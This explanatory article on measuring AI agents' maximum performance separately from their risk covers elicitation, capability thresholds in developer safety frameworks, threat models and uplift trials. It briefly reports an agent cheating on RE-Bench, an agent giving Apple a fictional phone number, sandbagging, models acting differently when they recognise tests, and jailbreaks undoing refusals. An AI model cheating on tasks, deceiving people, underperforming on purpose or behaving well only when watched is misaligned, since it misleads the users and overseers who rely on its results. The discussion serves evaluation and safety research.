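# The maximum performance of AI agents, and why it is assessed separately from their risks

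## What is an agent's maximum performance, and how does it differ from its risk?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Its maximum performance is the best result it reaches under favourable conditions, usually with good tools, ample computing power and help with obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested. Its risk is the harm that running it could cause, taking into account how likely that harm is. Maximum performance affects risk, since an agent that cannot write working attack code is unlikely to hurt anyone that way. But an agent capable of serious damage may never do any, because nobody asks it to, it refuses, or it has no access to anything worth damaging. Researchers often measure maximum performance separately, partly because they can control test conditions far more easily than real-world conditions.

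### The terms of measurement

A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes an agent as such a model inside a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that collects information from the surroundings, arranges it for the model and converts the model's output into actions. A scaffold may hold a memory, run the code that the model writes, or operate a keyboard and mouse, in which case the agent could in principle do anything that a remote worker does. What a model can do therefore depends partly on its scaffold. For example, a model that has no way of running code can't test whether its program works, but if the scaffold gives it a command line, it can run the program, read the error message and try again.

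Researchers mostly score agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as the share solved. Each attempt usually has a token budget, which limits how much text the agent may read and write, measured in word pieces called tokens. An agent that uses up its budget before finishing a task fails that task, even if it was nearly done.

A time horizon expresses benchmark results in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person would need to do a task. It is the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the agent itself may need ten minutes or a day. Like any other score, the horizon depends on the scaffold and budget as well as the model.

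### Typical and maximum performance in people

Work psychologists distinguished between best and ordinary performance long before AI agents existed. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) traces the distinction to Lee Cronbach, who divided the tests that employers give applicants into two kinds. On a test of maximum performance, such as an ability test, candidates try for their best possible score. A test of typical performance concerns, in Cronbach's words, "not what the person can do but what he does".

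In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli extended the distinction from tests to jobs. They argued that maximum performance occurs when workers know that someone is evaluating them, have been told to do their very best, and are assessed for a short enough time to stay focused. Typical performance occurs over a long period when workers have not been told to do their best and do not feel watched. In their data on supermarket cashiers, speed and accuracy in a few timed sessions were only weakly related to how the cashiers worked over ordinary shifts.

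Their explanation was that maximum conditions raise everyone's motivation, so the remaining differences in performance are mostly due to ability. Klehe and Latham tested this on MBA students at a Canadian university. Peers rated the teamwork of 167 students, both over the term and over five days of maximum conditions. Ability and motivation both predicted typical performance, but only ability predicted maximum performance. The result is suggestive rather than conclusive, because only 79 of the students supplied the measures of motivation and five days is long for a period of maximum performance.

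People who test AI agents try to raise everything except the skill in question as high as it will go, so that they can read the result as a measure of that skill. They do this through elicitation, which means drawing out an agent's best performance with prompts, tools, training, computing power or human help. How much elicitation to use depends on the purpose of the test. According to *Evaluated Properties*, a textbook chapter on testing AI for safety, tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to find an upper bound and therefore use the strongest elicitation available, whereas ordinary capability tests often use only as much as the agent will get in practice.

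The comparison with human workers is weak in other respects. People's best performance differs from their usual performance mostly in effort, and an employer can simply ask for effort. Asking a language model to do its best is only one of many possible prompts. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) collect cases in which models did better with worked examples in the prompt, instructions to write out their reasoning, a different way of sampling outputs, or a different way of splitting text into tokens. Writing out reasoning is somewhat like taking more care, but splitting text differently has no obvious counterpart in human work.

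The length of the assessment also differs. Sackett and his colleagues wanted short assessments because people lose focus, while an evaluator looking for an agent's maximum will often let it run longer. Sackett later described maximum performance as what a person can produce on demand, which excludes lucky streaks. A lucky success can count for an agent, however, because an agent is easy to run repeatedly and a user who needs only one success can discard the failures.

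Sackett and his colleagues conceded that typical and maximum performance lie on a continuum, and this is also true of agents, perhaps more so. Nobody knows which conditions are most favourable for a given model, and someone may later build a better scaffold for it. A reported maximum is therefore the best performance anyone has reached so far, and the report ought to state the conditions under which it was reached.

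### What "can" means for a model

If a score depends so heavily on conditions, it is not obvious what it means to say that a model *can* do something. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin begin with what they take to be the working assumption in machine learning, that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions. These conditions include the prompt, the scaffold and the way outputs are sampled. Requiring reliability rules out lucky guesses. A program that emits random text will eventually produce a correct proof, but nobody would credit it with mathematical ability.

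The assumption also helps explain failure under bad conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who misunderstands the wording of a question and so fails a test of whether she understands that other people can hold false beliefs. Cognitive scientists call the underlying ability competence and its expression on a given occasion performance. Both good and bad performance can mislead about competence, but *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) observes that researchers have applied the distinction to language models almost entirely to cast doubt on good results. For anyone estimating a maximum, the greater danger is mistaking a low score for an inability.

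Harding and Sharadin argue that the working assumption fails to exclude success by coincidence. Suppose a user instructs a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the right answer without doing any addition. In a real case, BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of logical inference largely by following three crude rules, one of which was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples on which the rules gave wrong answers. In another, GPT-4 turned out to have memorised most of a standard dataset of causes and effects.

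So they add a condition. They say a model has a capability exactly when, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds *if it tries*. Trying, in their sense, requires no will or intention: a model tries to add if adding is the best explanation of its output. They also propose a test. The output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change does not matter. A model that is adding will answer 58 when 24 replaces 23, and will still answer 57 when "the sum of" replaces the plus sign. The model that was told to say 57 fails the first part of the test. An evaluator using this test discards the outputs that fail and scores the model on the rest.

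The condition helps evaluators interpret agents' results. *Evaluated Properties* mentions a run on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, in which an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model cheated instead of solving the task. The chapter concludes that the run leaves open whether the agent had the relevant skill. Harding and Sharadin's account explains why, since the agent was not trying to do the task in the intended sense. They acknowledge that if an evaluator excludes most of the attempts under this rule, the few that remain support only a weak claim.

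Developers use human ratings to train models to refuse harmful requests. The refusals can often be overcome with a "jailbreak", a prompt written to get around them, or with a little further training. The model then produces the harmful text about as well as it did before the safety training. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, safety training mostly reduced how often the model tries and had little effect on what happens when it does. A refusal during a test is therefore poor evidence that a model can't do the task.

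But training could work so perfectly that no prompt could get a model to produce hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. Philosophers have long raised this kind of objection to similar accounts of human ability. To fix the problem, Harding and Sharadin propose requiring that some action leading to the result be practically available to the model, which roughly means that the model has a real probability of taking it. They are unsure whether the "if it tried" claim is even definitely true or false in such a case.

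The test for trying cannot separate two abilities that always produce the same outputs. For some tasks, such as translation, it may also be hard to find any change to the input that does not matter. Harding and Sharadin think some cases will require looking at the computation inside the model. They developed the test for language models that only handle text, and left open how it would work for systems that contain such models. It seems hard to apply to an agent that takes several hundred actions over a day, because a small change at the start can alter everything after it. For agents, "capability" is best taken to mean what the agent can do under stated conditions if it tries, though judging whether it tried will often depend on someone reading the record of the run.

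### Two agents with the same average

"Reliably" can also refer either to an agent's average success rate across tasks or to its consistency on each task. Suppose agent A always solves the same five of ten tasks and never solves the other five, while agent B solves each of the ten half the time. Both average 50%, and a benchmark that allows one attempt per task cannot be expected to distinguish them.

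If each agent gets five attempts at every task, A still solves five tasks. B has a 1 in 32 chance of failing a given task all five times, so on average it solves about 9.7 of the ten tasks at least once. If an agent must instead succeed on all five attempts, A still solves five tasks, but B solves only about 0.3 on average.

| Expected number of tasks solved, out of 10 | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
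| On a single attempt | 5 | 5 |
| At least once in five attempts | 5 | 9.7 |
| On all five attempts | 5 | 0.3 |

The second row shows reach, the share of tasks an agent can solve at least once in several attempts. The third shows reliability, or how consistently it solves them. B's figures assume that the attempts are independent. If B tends to fail for the same reason each time, its reach will be smaller.

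Which row matters depends on who is using the agent and for what. Someone trying to break into a computer system can see at once whether an attack has worked and loses little by failing four times, so B is the more worrying agent. A patient who asks for a drug dose gets one answer and can't easily check it, so A would be better for them on the tasks it can do. On the related question of thresholds, Harding and Sharadin argue that for some harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern.

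### What an agent tends to do

An agent's capability does not include its propensity, which is what it does when it could act in several ways. In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's example, a model may know how to teach someone to make a biological weapon and still refrain from doing so.

The two quantities behave differently in the mathematics. In the standard model from educational testing, the probability of solving a task is

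P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is how sharply success depends on the gap between them. When ability equals difficulty the probability is one half, and more ability always helps. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, replace the single curve with a product of two:

P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

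Now θ is the strength of a tendency, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper edges of a suitable band, and A scales the peak to one. Success is likely only inside the band. A choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500 illustrates this. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15. An agent that is too cautious takes the $10, and a reckless one goes for the $500.

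They used prompts to push models from six families towards one tendency or its opposite, and found that capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The gain seems to depend on the task. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it appeared with the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge, on question sets where half the questions had no answer in the text provided. The paper extends the method to 28 propensities, but its results show that the instruments are still rough. A second language model judged which strengths of a tendency, on a seven-level scale, would lead to the right answer on each test item. Its range matched the intended one exactly on 30.5% of items, and was within one level at both ends on 83.2%.

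Propensity also affects scores that seem to measure only capability. A model with excellent communication skills may do badly on a test of persuasion because it has little tendency to manipulate. Conversely, a model can become more truthful just by knowing more, because truthfulness requires both knowing the facts and reporting them honestly, as *Evaluated Properties* notes.

### From capability to risk

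Besides capability, the risk of running an agent depends on at least these things:

- Its propensities, including what it does when instructions are vague or an obstacle gets in the way.
- The intent of the user. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. A model that cannot create malware by itself might still enable an inexperienced programmer to create some.
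- Access to tools and systems: which accounts, files, networks and machines the scaffold connects to the model.
- Safeguards, meaning refusals, filters, access limits and monitoring. A perfect content filter, on Harding and Sharadin's account, leaves the model's general ability intact while the deployed system loses it.
- The exposure of those who could be harmed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that harm generally depends on what happens in the world after the model produces its output. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar point about setting, since the same skill at classification means one thing in criminal justice and another in recommending films.

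These do not combine in any simple formula, partly because they depend on capability. *Evaluated Properties* observes that some safeguards hold only because current agents lack the planning skill to get around them. A more capable agent could defeat such a safeguard even if no one had changed it.

An agent's risk can vary widely while its capability stays fixed. For example, a dental practice and a company might use the same agent, with the same model and email software, which writes clear and persuasive messages in every test. The dental practice uses it to draft appointment reminders. The agent can read only the diary, a receptionist reads each draft before sending it, and a patient who gets a wrong date can telephone. A mistake means a wasted trip for somebody. The company connects the agent to its finance director's email account, where it can read years of correspondence and send messages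 without review, and the company's staff are used to paying invoices on the strength of an email. If the agent tends to press on when an instruction is unclear, it could send confidential figures to the wrong list or lead staff to pay the wrong supplier, even without ill intent.

Now suppose a fraudster gets control of the second account. Harding and Sharadin list effective phishing emails, messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords, among the AI abilities that worry people. But a good phishing email needs mostly the same things as any good email: a plausible tone, the right details and a clear request. The agent would score the same on a writing test whether the fraudster or the receptionist was using it. Requiring a second person to confirm every payment by telephone would greatly reduce the danger without changing the agent. A less capable agent with access to the finance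 director's account could easily do more harm than the more capable one at the dentist's.

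## Why are capability and risk assessed separately, and how are the results joined again?

A test of the model alone could not have distinguished the dental practice's agent from the one in the finance director's email account, because they differed only in their users, access and checks. AI developers therefore tend to assess risk in two stages. They first measure what a model can do under favourable conditions, then judge what harm could follow from releasing it to certain people with certain safeguards. There are good reasons for this order, though some have weakened as models have improved. The approach also works only if somebody carries out the second stage.

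### The division of 2023 and what became of it

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed the division that developers' safety policies still largely follow. The 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such harm could come from people misusing a model, or from misalignment, where the model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

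"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) proposes two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations measure whether a model can cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations measure whether it is inclined to. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities: attacking computer systems, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building AI systems, awareness of its own situation, and spreading copies of itself.

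The results of capability tests determine how strong a developer's controls against misuse and evidence of alignment must be. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it were misused or misaligned. To release such a model, they would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence from alignment evaluations that it will behave as intended.

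Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluations to be harder to build than capability evaluations. A model shows a capability by succeeding in one suitable setting, but good behaviour has to hold across many settings, including some that nobody has thought of. For example, an agent's statement that it does not object to being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

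Most developers turned the capability half of this scheme into thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a non-profit that tests AI models, describes these as levels of capability that would pose severe risk and require strong new safeguards. Only seven of the twelve policies covered elicitation at the time. This is a serious gap, because a model can easily score below a threshold if testers don't try hard to bring out its best performance.

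OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability thresholds: a High model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical model could open up new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to sufficiently reducing the associated risks before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. The company judges the likelihood of harm using threat models, which describe how an AI system could lead to a particular harm and take the company's safeguards into account. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach.

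OpenAI applied the Critical rule in the summer of 2026. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the threshold. Two days later it began releasing the model, but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The capability finding changed the terms of the release but did not by itself determine whether OpenAI would release the model.

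Google DeepMind also separates the two stages. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* places an "inherent risk assessment" before risk mitigation. This assessment includes identifying risks, analysing the model's capabilities and explicitly deciding whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels". According to an outside summary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger a proportionate assessment once a risk becomes significant but before the model reaches a critical level.

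Anthropic has moved furthest from a pure capability test. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model if the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they were above a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July adds Risk Reports every three to six months. These must combine the threat models, the evidence on capabilities and behaviour, and the safeguards, and then estimate the remaining risk.

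One threshold in the new policy depends partly on how people use an AI system. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A model could cross this threshold without becoming more capable if a company gave it more access.

### Reasons for measuring capability first

The assumption of misuse or misalignment makes some questions easy to answer. If a model could not cause a given harm even with a determined attacker directing it and no safeguards in place, the developer doesn't need to know what the model tends to do and can skip the difficult work of alignment evaluation for that harm.

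This saves a lot of effort with weak models, but it applies to fewer of the leading models as they improve. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It added that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and required more subjective assessments than it would like, so it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. In its July policy, Anthropic expects the same change in arguments about misaligned systems. These may rely heavily on capability limits while the risk is merely plausible, but will later also need monitoring, restrictions and evidence about propensity. Even for weak models, the argument depends on how good the elicitation was.

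Measuring capability separately also avoids repeating work, because one capability can be relevant to many threat models. An agent that is good at finding flaws in software could help a ransomware gang, a spy agency or a company's own security team. Evaluators can measure the skill once and apply the result to each case. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a 2025 post by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, recommends that each organisation tailor its threat models to its own concerns, so a bank and a hospital could draw different conclusions from the same score.

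However, the measurement depends partly on the threat model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum on its member AI developers' practices, advises evaluators to match their elicitation to what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve. A sophisticated group may be able to remove a model's safety training, while a less skilled attacker depends on easily available tools and common jailbreaks. Evaluators therefore need at least a rough idea of the attacker before they run the test, because a result that assumes amateurs may greatly underestimate what a government could get the model to do.

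Risk estimates also need facts that no test of the model provides. The Frontier Model Forum mentions the number of people who might attempt the harm, how likely they are to pursue it, and their chance of success in real conditions. Shevlane and colleagues add that a model may later use tools that did not exist when it was tested, or that society may prove less resilient than expected. If the capability result is recorded separately, a developer can revise the rest of the estimate when users or safeguards change, without repeating the tests.

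### When the agent knows it is being tested

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and may change their behaviour as a result. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (2026) that this matters much more for alignment than for capability. An agent that completes a task has shown that it can do the task, even if it knew about the test, whereas an agent that behaves well may be doing so because it is being tested.

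Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in real use. A well-behaved model passes the alignment test 99% of the time. A badly behaved model that doesn't recognise the test passes it 20% of the time. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that it is badly behaved:

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 2.2%.

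Now suppose that a badly behaved model does recognise the test and passes it 95% of the time. The same calculation gives about 9.6%, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing. When a model succeeds at a capability test, this problem does not arise, because a model that can't write a working program will rarely produce one, even if it recognises the test.

Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it and which kinds of help it could ask for, because they feared that it would otherwise avoid asking for help and do worse than it could. While publishing an iPhone app, the agent gave Apple a fictional telephone number. Kapoor and colleagues think one reason could be that it knew about the evaluation. Its success was still good evidence of its ability, but its conduct was harder to interpret because it may have acted differently knowing it was being evaluated.

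The argument applies only when the model succeeds. A model that knows it is being tested might fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging, and its low score would then be weak evidence about its ability. When the Frontier Model Forum wrote its report, it did not think that models were doing this of their own accord to a significant degree, but it expected the problem to grow. Success also counts only if the agent really did the task, and the agent that cheated on RE-Bench did not.

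### Readers who are not asking about harm

Many people want performance figures for reasons unrelated to risk. A buyer wants to know whether an agent can handle invoices, an economist which jobs it might change, and a forecaster how fast agents are improving. A risk estimate would be of little use to them, and they can't work out the performance figure from it.

Different readers also need different figures. A buyer usually cares about average performance and reliability, whereas Kapoor and colleagues want the best case because it gives early warning of abilities that may soon be cheap and common. They suggest that companies could use such results for planning and that policymakers could use them to gain time to prepare. A software firm could use their app experiment to plan for automation, and Apple, which they told about it a month before publication, could use it to prepare for spam.

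### Objections to the separation

Many of the skills listed as dangerous capabilities are ones that people want to buy. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber capabilities should help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them, and both groups search for vulnerabilities in much the same way. Shevlane and colleagues left web browsing and understanding text off their list because these skills are so generally useful, although both could contribute to extreme harm. If the same skill is both useful and harmful, it seems misleading to call a test of it a test for a *dangerous* capability.

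The name is misleading, but the objection supports separating capability from risk more than merging them. As with the phishing emails, developers need a threat model to determine in whose hands the skill is dangerous. When a result is worrying, they often can't remove the harmful use of a skill without losing the beneficial one, so they restrict access instead. Anthropic, for example, uses automated filters and exempts trusted users from some of them.

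Some frameworks appear to reject the separation. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) present a method developed at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, for organisations that want to deploy agents. They define capabilities as the actions an agent can carry out on its own with its tools and resources, such as making payments, changing files or publishing official statements. They hold that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier and need stricter controls.

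On this definition, the finance director's agent has more capabilities than the dentist's, even though both use the same model. The disagreement is mostly about words, since Khoo and colleagues count as capability much of what other evaluators would call access. Their approach is more practical for an organisation that can't run its own tests, because it can at least list its agents' permissions. But the list doesn't show how well an agent would carry out an attack if somebody took control of it.

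A more troubling objection is that separation allows people to improve performance without anyone accounting for harm. Evaluation can also improve performance. Shevlane and colleagues point out that others can train models on datasets made for testing dangerous capabilities, and that an elicitation technique could help a malicious user as well as an evaluator. Published results might lead governments to invest in new weapons, and a company that learns from them that it is falling behind its competitors might cut back on safety to catch up.

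A researcher could closely follow two published guides to capability assessment and never estimate how much harm a model might do. Irregular's post explains how to measure capability but leaves out how to build threat models in detail. The Frontier Model Forum's report covers capability assessment but not the alignment of models or the effectiveness of new safeguards. Both choices are reasonable for a single document, but they make it easy to leave the risk assessment to somebody else.

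Defenders of the separation can reply that most complicated work is divided among specialists, and that an expert in measuring software skills may know nothing about terrorist groups. Shevlane and colleagues also suggest ways to limit the side effects. Developers could tell one another promptly about alignment problems, but report dangerous capabilities only when a model passes a high threshold, which reveals less about its general performance. These replies are fairly convincing for a company that has committed to assessing risk before release, but much less so for someone who publishes a better scaffold on the internet without any such commitment.

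The objection I consider hardest to answer concerns the thresholds themselves.

People can treat a capability threshold as a risk estimate even when nobody has estimated the risk. The threshold "Could significantly help someone with a science degree make a weapon" includes no number of people, probability or allowance for safeguards, though it sounds like a judgement of risk. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that its report gives no detailed guidance on when a capability becomes concerning enough to need additional safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, criticises the framework for not discussing the details of its capability evaluations and not yet specifying the responses to Critical thresholds.

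There are two good arguments for using a threshold. A developer that sets one in advance has less room to talk itself into a release when the results come in. A numerical estimate also might be no better, since the Frontier Model Forum reports no consensus on how to turn results from even the most realistic test into a quantity of real-world risk. It is therefore defensible to use a threshold to trigger more safeguards or closer study, but much harder to defend a decision to stop examining a model because it falls below the threshold.

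Anthropic's Risk Reports partly answer the objection, because they must discuss the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

### From a score to a capability level

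In Irregular's method, evaluators test an agent on tasks at several levels of difficulty. They run it on each task several times and calculate its success rate at each level. The rate usually falls from near 100% at the easiest level to near zero at the hardest. The agent's capability level for the skill is the difficulty at which its success rate crosses a threshold chosen in advance, such as 10%.

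The levels then have to meet the threat models. Irregular assumes that an attacker can usually carry out a threat in several ways, each with its own set of minimum requirements. An agent poses the threat if it satisfies every requirement in at least one set. In symbols, if s(d) is the success rate at difficulty d and t is the chosen rate, the capability level is

L = the highest d for which s(d) ≥ t,

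and a set of requirements is met when L is at least as high as the minimum for every skill in the set.

The following figures are invented. They describe an agent's success at three skills involved in attacking a large company's network.

| Skill | Difficulty 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Level at t = 10% | Level at t = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff by email | 100% | 95% | 80% | 40% | 12% | 5 | 3 |
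| Breaking into a machine | 90% | 60% | 25% | 8% | 0% | 3 | 2 |
| Moving to other machines | 70% | 30% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 1 |

Suppose there are two ways to carry out the attack. A purely technical attack needs level 4 at breaking in and level 3 at moving between machines. An attack that starts with a deceptive email needs level 4 at deception but only level 2 at the other two skills. With the 10% rule, the agent can't manage the technical attack but meets every requirement of the email attack, so it counts as a threat. With a 50% rule, the same agent meets neither set of requirements, so the choice of success rate alone determines whether it counts as a threat.

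A low success rate can be enough for attackers who can keep trying, since a 10% rate gives a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. But an attack succeeds only if every step does. At the difficulty levels the email attack requires, the agent succeeds at the three steps 40%, 60% and 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, all three succeed in about 7% of attempts. At the minimum rate of 10% per step, they would all succeed only once in a thousand attempts. It therefore matters a great deal whether the attacker can repeat a failed step or must start again, perhaps after alerting the victim, and the separate capability levels don't include this.

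### Three ways of assessing a threat

The Frontier Model Forum describes three common kinds of assessment, which differ mainly in how closely they resemble the harm being assessed. Developers may run them in parallel, but in principle they start with the one that takes the fewest resources and move on to another only if the results are inconclusive.

A *relative capability assessment* compares a new model with one the developer has already assessed. If the new model is consistently weaker than a model judged safe without safeguards, the developer can treat it as safe too. If it is about as capable as a model that needed safeguards, the same safeguards may be enough. Developers can make this comparison within days using automated benchmarks. It is less reliable near a threshold, where a small gain in score may correspond to a large gain in real skill. It may also miss a new kind of ability.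 For example, a model that can operate a computer might deserve closer study even if its benchmark scores are unremarkable.

In a *bottleneck assessment*, experts identify something that currently stops people from causing the harm, such as a lack of practical laboratory skill, and evaluators test whether the model removes that obstacle. The evaluators often use a version of the model that seldom refuses, since attackers may get around refusals. If a novice using the model remains far below expert level, the developer can take this as evidence that the obstacle remains. This reasoning holds only if the experts chose the right obstacle. An attacker might also combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at practical detail, neither of which would remove the obstacle by itself.

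A *threat simulation assessment* reproduces much of the path to harm, using safe substitutes for the dangerous parts. Evaluators might give novices a series of laboratory tasks, let half of them use a model, and compare the results. Or they might have an agent attack a test network without human help. These studies give the most direct evidence but are expensive, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically to assess the general state of the technology instead of repeating them for every model.

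A simulation yields an estimate of uplift, the increase in success that comes from having the model. To get from uplift to risk, the Frontier Model Forum suggests combining it with the facts about attackers that a test lacks. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. With an additional factor for safeguards, the expected number of extra successful attacks in a year is

N × a × g × (s₁ − s₀),

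where N is the number of people who could try, a is the share who do, g is the share of those who get past the safeguards, and s₁ and s₀ are the chances of success with and without the model. Suppose 10,000 people could attempt an attack, one in a thousand tries each year, and the model raises their chance of success from 2% to 4%. Without safeguards, this comes to 0.2 extra successes a year, or one every five years. If safeguards stop nine attackers in ten from getting the model's help, it falls to one every fifty years.

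The capability test provides only the last term. The formula also assumes that the model does not lead more people to try, which may be wrong. The result still has to be weighted by the harm each success would do. For rare and catastrophic attacks, N and a are very uncertain, so the final figure may be little more than a guess even when the trial was excellent.

### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

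In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this kind. They asked 153 novices to do laboratory tasks related to work with viruses, and compared those who could use AI models from mid-2025 with those who had only the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

The completion rates showed no benefit to novices from using the models, but the trial was too small to rule one out. The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so one more success would have made the groups nearly equal. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a fifth or nearly tripling it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial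 would need about 320 people in each group, some four times as many as this one had.

The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. If the models had enabled half of the novices to complete the sequence, the effect would have been obvious. The trial also tested people on physical work, which is much closer to the bottleneck than a written test of biological knowledge. But a trial differs from a real attempt in ways that could make the estimate too high or too low. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the organisers of such studies remove obstacles that attackers would face, by setting a clear goal and providing laboratories and materials. A determined attacker, though, might work longer than a volunteer and learn to use the model better.

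Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use known kinds of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few leading specialists, perhaps some hundreds worldwide, whom it would otherwise have to recruit. In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic judged that its models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

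The trial does not contradict the judgement on CB-1, because Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and Anthropic judged models released up to a year later. As of October 2026, no similar laboratory trial with the newer models appears to have been published. A company deciding on safeguards also has reason to act before the evidence is conclusive, because missing a dangerous capability would be far worse than protecting against one that turns out not to exist. The Frontier Model Forum gives the same reason for sending doubtful cases on to further assessment.

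The trial has almost no bearing on CB-2, which concerns well-funded experts rather than novices. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still judged that it had not crossed CB-2. These statements are consistent because the threshold requires a model to replace a leading specialist, which is more than significant help. A model can therefore increase the danger from such teams while remaining below CB-2.

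Neither judgement is an estimate of risk. If a model reaches CB-1, Anthropic has committed to filtering dangerous requests, controlling who may bypass the filters, continually searching for jailbreaks, and protecting the model from theft. The remaining danger depends on how many people want to get past these measures and how often they do. Hong and colleagues did not set out to measure either.

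## How do evaluators draw out an agent's best performance?

A developer that places a model below a threshold such as CB-2 assumes that its testers came close to the model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test showed and what better elicitation would have shown. Evaluators try to narrow this gap by improving the agent before they score it and by reading the records of its failed runs to see what went wrong.

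### METR's procedure

In March 2024, METR published an early description of the method, mainly for tests of whether a model can act on its own. The method aims for a score that reflects what people could get out of the model with moderate further work, without the evaluator having to do all of that work first.

METR gives several reasons for evaluators to try to improve a model's performance rather than test it as it comes. A thief or an employee could train the model further. If the developer releases it widely, users will try prompts and tools that no evaluator thought of. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the tasks in the test while keeping most of its abilities. This is less likely to succeed if the evaluator has also worked on the model.

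The evaluator starts by giving the model basic training in following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal over many steps, along with the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the scaffold must let the model reason in writing, run commands and see the output. It must also handle tasks whose record outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the evaluator uses the one that performs best. A new model that seems worse than its predecessors at basics such as calling tools in the right format probably needs more work before testing.

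Next, the evaluator runs the agent on a development set of practice tasks and looks for the most important causes of failure. The evaluator fixes what they can, runs the tasks again and looks at what still goes wrong. This continues until no major type of failure remains, or until the evaluator has dealt with the five most important types and new ones keep appearing.

Some failures deserve fixing more than others, so METR sorts them by how easily further work would remove them.

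| Type of failure | What distinguishes it | Examples | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
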